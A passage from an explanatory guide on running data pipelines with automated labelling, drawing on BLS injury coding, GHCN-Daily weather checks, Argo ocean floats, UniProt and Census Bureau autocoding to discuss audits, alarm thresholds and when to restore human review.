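DSL beat human labels alone in every case, and the gain was about equal to that from collecting 20–60% more human labels. Using probabilities instead of the chosen labels helped a little more, and they cost nothing extra if the team asks for them at the start. The choice of correction matters, because the unweighted difference estimator did worse than human labels alone on the comments and protest reports when it used the chosen labels. Wang and Li measured the size of the errors, not how many real effects each method missed, so their results don't directly contradict those of Baumann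 and colleagues.

On the protest reports, the uncorrected labels came even closer, with typical errors of 3.4 to 4.1 points. The models' bias was evidently smaller than the noise from relying on 450 human labels. But on the news sentences, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities were off by 16.8 points, compared with 11.3 after correction. A team can't tell whether correction would improve its estimate without checking a sample.

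Baumann and colleagues suggest leaving the combined labels uncorrected when missing a real effect would be worse than reporting a false one. This is risky if the errors differ between groups, because the result may point in the wrong direction. Checking more records, or choosing better which ones to check, is safer. In the example with 100,000 records, moving 200 of the 1,000 checks from negative to positive labels cut the standard error by about a fifth without adding any checks.

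## Running a data service without checking every record

A checked sample can correct one estimate from one dataset, but a data service may publish for decades while its instruments, categories and software change. Four long-running services handle this differently. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which codes reports of workplace injuries, and the weather archive GHCN-Daily publish most of their data without a person checking each record. The Argo network of ocean floats and the protein database UniProt also release unchecked records, but they mark them as unchecked, and experts later examine some or all of them.

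### Coding workplace injuries

Employers send BLS more than 200,000 injury descriptions a year, such as "slipped on wet floor and fell" for a cleaner. BLS gives each one six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and the injury's main and secondary sources. Staff assigned every code by hand until BLS let a classifier assign 26% of the occupation codes for 2014. According to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the classifier assigned about 85% of all codes for 2019 and 92% for 2021–22.

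BLS had good grounds for this because it had measured the accuracy of its staff as well as its software. It took 1,000 cases from 2011, hid the existing codes, and had three experts in different regions code each case. National experts then settled the disagreements. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* compares both methods with these reference labels. The computer got 74% of occupations right, and the existing human process got 68%. The figures were 62% and 52% for events, and 87% and 85% for part of the body, where the gap was smallest. The human process was already careful, with regional and national reviewers and automatic consistency checks.

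*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) reports that a later neural network made 39% fewer errors than the human process. BLS has since moved to a newer type of model, so these figures don't describe the current one. More reviewers would probably not have closed the gap, because pairs of the experts agreed on only 70.4% of codes on average. A job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two codes, and checking it again can't show which is right.

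To set the confidence threshold, Measure tried many values. For each, he combined the machine's codes above the threshold with the human codes below it and compared the result with the experts' codes. This method gives people the cases they handle better than the machine, even if the machine is better on average. According to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, BLS first used the automatic codes only for review and gradually expanded their use.

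People still code whatever falls below the threshold, and their share of the work can grow again. The table, from BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), gives the percentage of codes the machine assigned.

| Code | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 90 | 65 | 83 | 89 |
| Nature of injury | 94 | 73 | 95 | 72 |
| Part of body | 91 | 70 | 95 | 82 |
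| Event | 73 | 66 | 93 | 81 |
| Source | 71 | 50 | 92 | 84 |
| Secondary source | 91 | 73 | 94 | 79 |

For 2020, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the disease was new and the cases were numerous. The share coded automatically recovered once BLS added those cases to the training data. For 2023, BLS adopted a new classification of injuries and could convert its old training data only imperfectly, so the automatic share fell to 81%. The share rose for occupation codes, which follow a separate classification.

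### Flagging bad weather readings

GHCN-Daily, run by the US agency NOAA, holds daily temperature, rain and snow readings from more than 100,000 stations. Its checks are fixed rules, not AI, but they also run without human review. One rule flags a maximum temperature that repeats for 20 readings in a row, and another flags readings that are very different from those at nearby stations. NOAA's *Global Historical Climatology Network daily (GHCNd)* reports that the rules flag about 0.3% of nearly 2 billion values. It estimates that only 1–2% of the flags are false, meaning the reading was valid.

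That estimate comes from Durre, Menne and colleagues (2010), in *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations*. They ran each rule at several thresholds and drew random samples of the values it flagged. They inspected about 2,000 values in all by hand, comparing them with scans of the observers' original forms where possible, and counted each doubtful value as half a false flag. For each rule, they chose the threshold that caught the most errors while keeping false flags to 20% or less.

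Many of the samples had only ten values, too few to test the 20% limit well. Two false flags in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. The overall rate of false flags is low mainly because most flags come from contradictions, such as a daily maximum below the minimum, which are nearly always real errors. The rules that look for outliers or for disagreement with neighbours set far fewer flags, and roughly one in ten was false. These rules are the most likely to reject a genuine extreme, so a rate of 1–2% is too optimistic for someone who studies heatwaves.

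There is less evidence on missed errors. Durre and colleagues inspected 125 unflagged values and judged two of them (1.6%), both snow depths, to be wrong. That rate is several times the share of values that the rules flag, so the archive may contain more unflagged errors than flagged ones, although the sample is too small to be sure and missed errors are usually less extreme. NOAA still relies on the 2010 estimate, although the number of stations in the archive has more than doubled since then. For one snow rule, NOAA reports that half of the snowfall flags and three-quarters of the snow-depth flags are false.

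Removing the human check was possible partly because a flagged value stays in the file with its flag beside it, so a user can ignore a false flag. NOAA also rebuilds the archive every weekend from more than 25 sources, and Durre and colleagues considered it impractical for people to review the flagged values each time. Automatic rules treat the whole archive consistently, and anyone can reproduce the result.

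#### When a real extreme looks like an error

In June 2021, a heatwave in western North America broke some temperature records by as much as 5°C. The automatic checks for HadISD, an archive of station readings, rejected the hottest values at Agassiz in British Columbia (HadISD, *The June 2021 North American Heatwave and v3.1.2.202106p*, 2021). The checks can restore an odd value if readings at neighbouring stations support it, but these values were too extreme to qualify. The HadISD team found the mistake because they knew about the heatwave and went to look. They released the data with a warning, and users could restore the readings from a separate field in the file.

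The US weather services use people to check state records. *New Value for Washington Maximum Temperature Record at Hanford, WA* (Miller and Bair, 2022) describes how a committee of five examined 31 candidate readings from the same heatwave. The committee rejected the highest, 134°F, because it came from a river-monitoring network whose sensors sit above metal housings. After checking satellite images, calibration records and nearby stations, and holding four conference calls over five months, the committee voted 5–0 for a reading of 120°F at Hanford. An automatic rule that took the highest value would have chosen 134°F. Nobody could review 2 billion readings this carefully, but a state record is a single value that people will quote for decades.

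### Publishing first and checking later

An Argo float drifts deep in the ocean and measures temperature, salinity and pressure as it rises to the surface, about once every ten days. Each set of readings is called a profile. In March 2026, the US data centre alone held 1,734,939 standard profiles, according to NOAA's *AOML US Argo DAC Monthly Metrics* (2026).

Argo aims to release each profile within 12 hours of the float surfacing. Software runs 26 automatic tests on the profile, and nobody reviews it before release. Staff at BODC, the UK data centre, confirm each working day that the system is running, which is much less work than checking every profile. About a year later, a scientist examines the float's data and adjusts them if necessary. The test-ban data centre in Vienna also publishes automatic results first, but its analysts need only days to produce the reviewed ones.

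The wait is long because the most common worry is slow sensor drift. A salinity sensor that reads slightly higher each month can pass every test, since each profile looks much like the one before. Experts need about 12 months of data to see the trend, and then they have to decide whether the sensor or the sea has changed. Euro-Argo's *Real-Time and Delayed mode data* explains that an expert makes the final decision so that natural changes nobody has recorded before are not discarded as errors.

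Each profile is labeled with a letter. "R" means it has passed only the real-time tests, "A" means software has also applied a provisional adjustment, and "D" means an expert has assessed it. A weather forecaster can use an R profile today, and a climate researcher can wait for the D version.

The arrangement depends on experts having time to check the data. At a meeting in October 2024, Argo's steering team asked for an audit of any backlog in the expert checks, and the agenda included "orphan" floats and who would check them. According to the meeting report, Argo (2025), organisations that compile ocean data for climate research had begun to replace R profiles with D profiles sooner. Until a profile is replaced, their users have the version that experts haven't checked.

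### Keeping reviewed and unreviewed proteins apart

UniProt is a database of protein sequences, with descriptions of what each protein does. Its reviewed part, Swiss-Prot, contains entries that curators have written or checked, often from published experiments. By the 1990s, sequences were arriving faster than curators could review them. To maintain Swiss-Prot's standard, its managers put the rest in a separate part, TrEMBL, where software supplies the descriptions. In early 2025, Swiss-Prot had about 573,000 entries and TrEMBL about 250 million, so curators had reviewed roughly one in 440.

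Every UniProt entry page shows whether the entry is reviewed and gives the type of evidence for individual statements, such as an experiment or an automatic rule. Curators write many of those rules, and software learns others from the reviewed entries. UniProt kept its curators because their work on a few proteins supports the descriptions of many similar ones. An error in a reviewed entry can spread to many unreviewed ones, so the reviewed entries need to be very accurate.

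#### How errors spread through copying

Biologists have tested only a small fraction of known proteins in a laboratory. For most of the others, software copies the description of a similar protein. But similar enzymes can drive different chemical reactions, so some of the copied descriptions are wrong, and software may later copy those errors to other proteins.

Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of introducing an error. If every new entry copies a checked one, 5% of the new entries are wrong. If entries copy each other in a chain, the share that is wrong after *k* steps is

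1 − 0.95ᵏ

After ten steps this is 40%, although no single step was worse than the first. The formula shows why the source of a copied label matters, though real databases don't grow in simple chains and a second mistake can occasionally undo the first.

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked the descriptions of enzymes in four databases against the evidence for 37 families that laboratories had studied well. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, TrEMBL, GenBank NR and KEGG, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six broader groups that the families belonged to. For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the descriptions in at least one database were wrong. Most of the wrong descriptions gave a more specific function than the evidence supported. The error rate in GenBank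 NR rose between 1993 and 2005.

These groups contain similar enzymes with different functions, which makes them harder than average to annotate, so the percentages don't apply to whole databases. TrEMBL was also about as inaccurate as collections that didn't separate their reviewed entries. Separating the entries kept Swiss-Prot clean and let users choose it, but didn't improve the unreviewed entries.

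Later work suggests that the problem persists. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested 122 representative proteins from one class of enzymes in the laboratory. They inferred from the results and the proteins' structure that at least 78% of the sequences in the class were mislabelled, and that this share had grown over time. Across all classes in the same enzyme database, nearly 18% of sequences did not resemble any laboratory-tested member of their class. Some of those labels may still be right, so 18% isn't an error rate.

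### What must remain when review stops

Every record needs a mark that shows whether a person checked it. The mark should distinguish a careful look at one record from bulk approval, which some camera-trap exports fail to do. An invented entry for a wildlife survey might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Lynx |
| Assigned by | Classifier, version 4.2 |
| Confidence score | 0.93 |
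| Human check | None |
| Original file | Camera 17, image 4512 |
| Dataset version | 4 October 2026 |

The mark has to stay attached to the record, because a note on the project's website doesn't help someone who finds the lynx record in another database. GHCN-Daily attaches its marks to each value. NOAA's *README File for Daily Global Historical Climatology Network (GHCN-Daily)* lists codes for the source of the reading, how the observer measured it and which quality test it failed, including a code for values NOAA flagged after an official investigation.

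A team can use the model version to find every record that a faulty model labelled, and a researcher can cite the dataset version to identify exactly which data an analysis used. GHCN-Daily changes daily, and each update gets its own version number, such as 3.35-upd-2026100418 for one that began on 4 October 2026.

The team also has to keep the raw data, because once the data are deleted, nobody can go back to check a label or assign a better one. If the team can't afford to store everything, it should at least keep a random sample of each month's records, including those the pipeline discarded.

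Users need a way to report errors, and someone has to answer their reports. Argo and GHCN-Daily both publish a contact address. Users are good at spotting odd records, such as snow in the tropics, but their reports can't replace an audit. Few users would notice a plausible mistake, and a month without complaints may only mean that nobody looked.

### A monthly audit

An audit can show whether the error rate has risen since the first local test. Each month, the team draws 300 records at random from everything the pipeline processed, and experts label them without seeing the pipeline's output. At the pace of Ontario's staff, 300 images take 20 minutes.

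If the first test found an error rate of 2%, the team should expect about six errors a month. The number will vary by chance, so the team needs an alarm level that the count would seldom reach by chance alone. The table shows how often an audit would reach each of three possible levels.

| Alarm at | Sounds when the rate is still 2% | Sounds when the rate is 3% | Sounds when the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
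| 10 errors | 8% | 41% | 94% |
| 12 errors | 2% | 19% | 82% |
| 15 errors | 0.1% | 4% | 54% |

Setting the alarm at 12 is a reasonable compromise. It gives a false alarm in about 2% of audits, or roughly one year in five, and each audit has about a four in five chance of catching a rise to 5%. The chance that the first two audits after such a rise both miss it is 3%. Setting the alarm at ten would catch slightly more, but it would give false alarms in almost two years out of three, and people would soon stop taking it seriously.

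The audit detects small changes slowly. If the error rate rose to 3%, there would be about a 50% chance that the team still didn't know after three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise in a single audit, with the same risk of a false alarm, the team would have to check nearly 2,000 records.

#### What the audit misses

The audit can easily miss a failure in a rare category. If lynx make up 0.5% of the records and the classifier stops recognising them altogether, the overall error rate rises only from 2% to about 2.5%, and the alarm sounds in about 8% of audits. Lynx therefore still need separate checks.

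A fault at one site is just as hard to see. In a network of 500 cameras that each take the same number of images, one camera with entirely wrong labels raises the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The audit also can't detect records that never arrived, such as those from a camera that has stopped working, or mistakes that the experts and the classifier both make.

The audit would also miss errors shifting from one habitat to another, which can distort comparisons between habitats even if the total number of errors stays the same.

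Some of these faults show up in figures that are easy to collect. Software can count the labels in each category at each site every day and compare them with the same season in earlier years. A camera is worth checking if its animal count suddenly drops to zero or its lynx count doubles. Argo runs this kind of analysis daily on its whole network, with alerts for unusual data. A real change can look like an error in these counts, as the 2021 heatwave showed, so an alert should send the records to a person rather than delete them.

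### When to bring review back

Before human review stops, the team should write down what will restore it, while nobody has a stake in ignoring a bad result. One workable rule is to pause publication if the monthly audit finds 12 or more errors in 300 records, then immediately check another 300. If that sample also has 12 or more errors, people resume checking. With a true error rate of 2%, both samples would reach 12 by chance only about once in 2,800 audits.

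People may not have to resume checking every record. If the errors come from one category, site or model version, they can check only those records. They can start with records from before the last audit that found nothing wrong, since that audit may have missed the start of the problem. The rule should also specify when people can stop checking, for example after a retrained model passes a new test.

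Some events should trigger human review even if no alarm has gone off. BLS did this in 2020 for COVID-19 cases, which it identified with two keywords. A wildlife project could do the same when somebody confirms a new species in the area. Both need people who can still do the work. BLS could return to hand coding because its staff still coded the difficult cases every year. A wildlife survey can't restore review if it has lost everyone who can tell a lynx from a bobcat, even if its rules require it.

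### Changes that call for a fresh test

The monthly audit depends on the pipeline being unchanged since the team tested it. After a change, the old 2% may no longer apply, and one category can become less accurate while the total barely changes.

The US Census Bureau had this problem with the American Community Survey, in which people describe their jobs in their own words. The bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers, All* (2025) warns users that the 2024 figures for one occupation, a catch-all group of office workers, probably rose because of a planned change in coding procedures. Answers that coders would previously have spread across several occupations ended up in this one. The bureau adjusted the procedures, but the problem continued into the first months of the 2025 data.

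Late in 2025, the bureau also replaced its automatic coder with one based on a large language model. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of cases in which the machine assigns both industry and occupation rose from 28% to 52%, so clerks handle about 500,000 fewer cases a year. The confidence threshold gives an error rate of about 6%, the maximum the bureau allows for its clerks.

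The model was trained on clerks' codes from 2024, the year of the false rise. If those codes had the same fault, the model could have learned it, though further training on cases from 2023 and on "problematic" cases may have corrected this. A 6% limit on the overall error rate wouldn't reveal the fault, because one occupation is a small part of the total.

A team can compare two versions of a model with little labeling by running both on the same records and having experts label only the records where the versions disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 400 of 10,000 records. The experts find that the old version was right on 120, the new one on 230, and neither on 50. The new version therefore makes 110 fewer errors, which lowers the error rate by 1.1 percentage points. The other 9,600 records can't affect this difference, because both versions gave them the same label. The team should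 still retest rare categories, and it needs a random sample to measure the new version's error rate, because the two versions can share mistakes.

Changing categories can make old and new results impossible to compare, even if every label is correct. After the injury classification changed, BLS (2026) announced a break in the series for its 2023–2024 case data. A project that needs an unbroken trend should label at least one year's records under both systems.

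A new sensor can produce data that the existing checks weren't designed for. Argo's temperature and salinity sensors are mature and usually produce good raw data, but the raw data from its newer sensors for ocean chemistry and biology are typically unfit for research. Experts can therefore make a first adjustment after five or six profiles, about two months, and reassess the data when they have a longer record. For a wildlife survey, a new camera model with a different flash or resolution is a smaller change, but the team should still test a sample of the new images before combining them with the old ones.

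New sites need their own test because a network-wide audit includes few of their records. If ten of 500 cameras are new, only about six of the 300 audited records will come from them. Automatic checks may also be weaker at new sites. The rules in GHCN-Daily work best at stations with at least seven years of readings and three well-recorded neighbours within 75 kilometres, so they protect new, remote stations least. People should therefore review a new site's records until there are enough for a local test.
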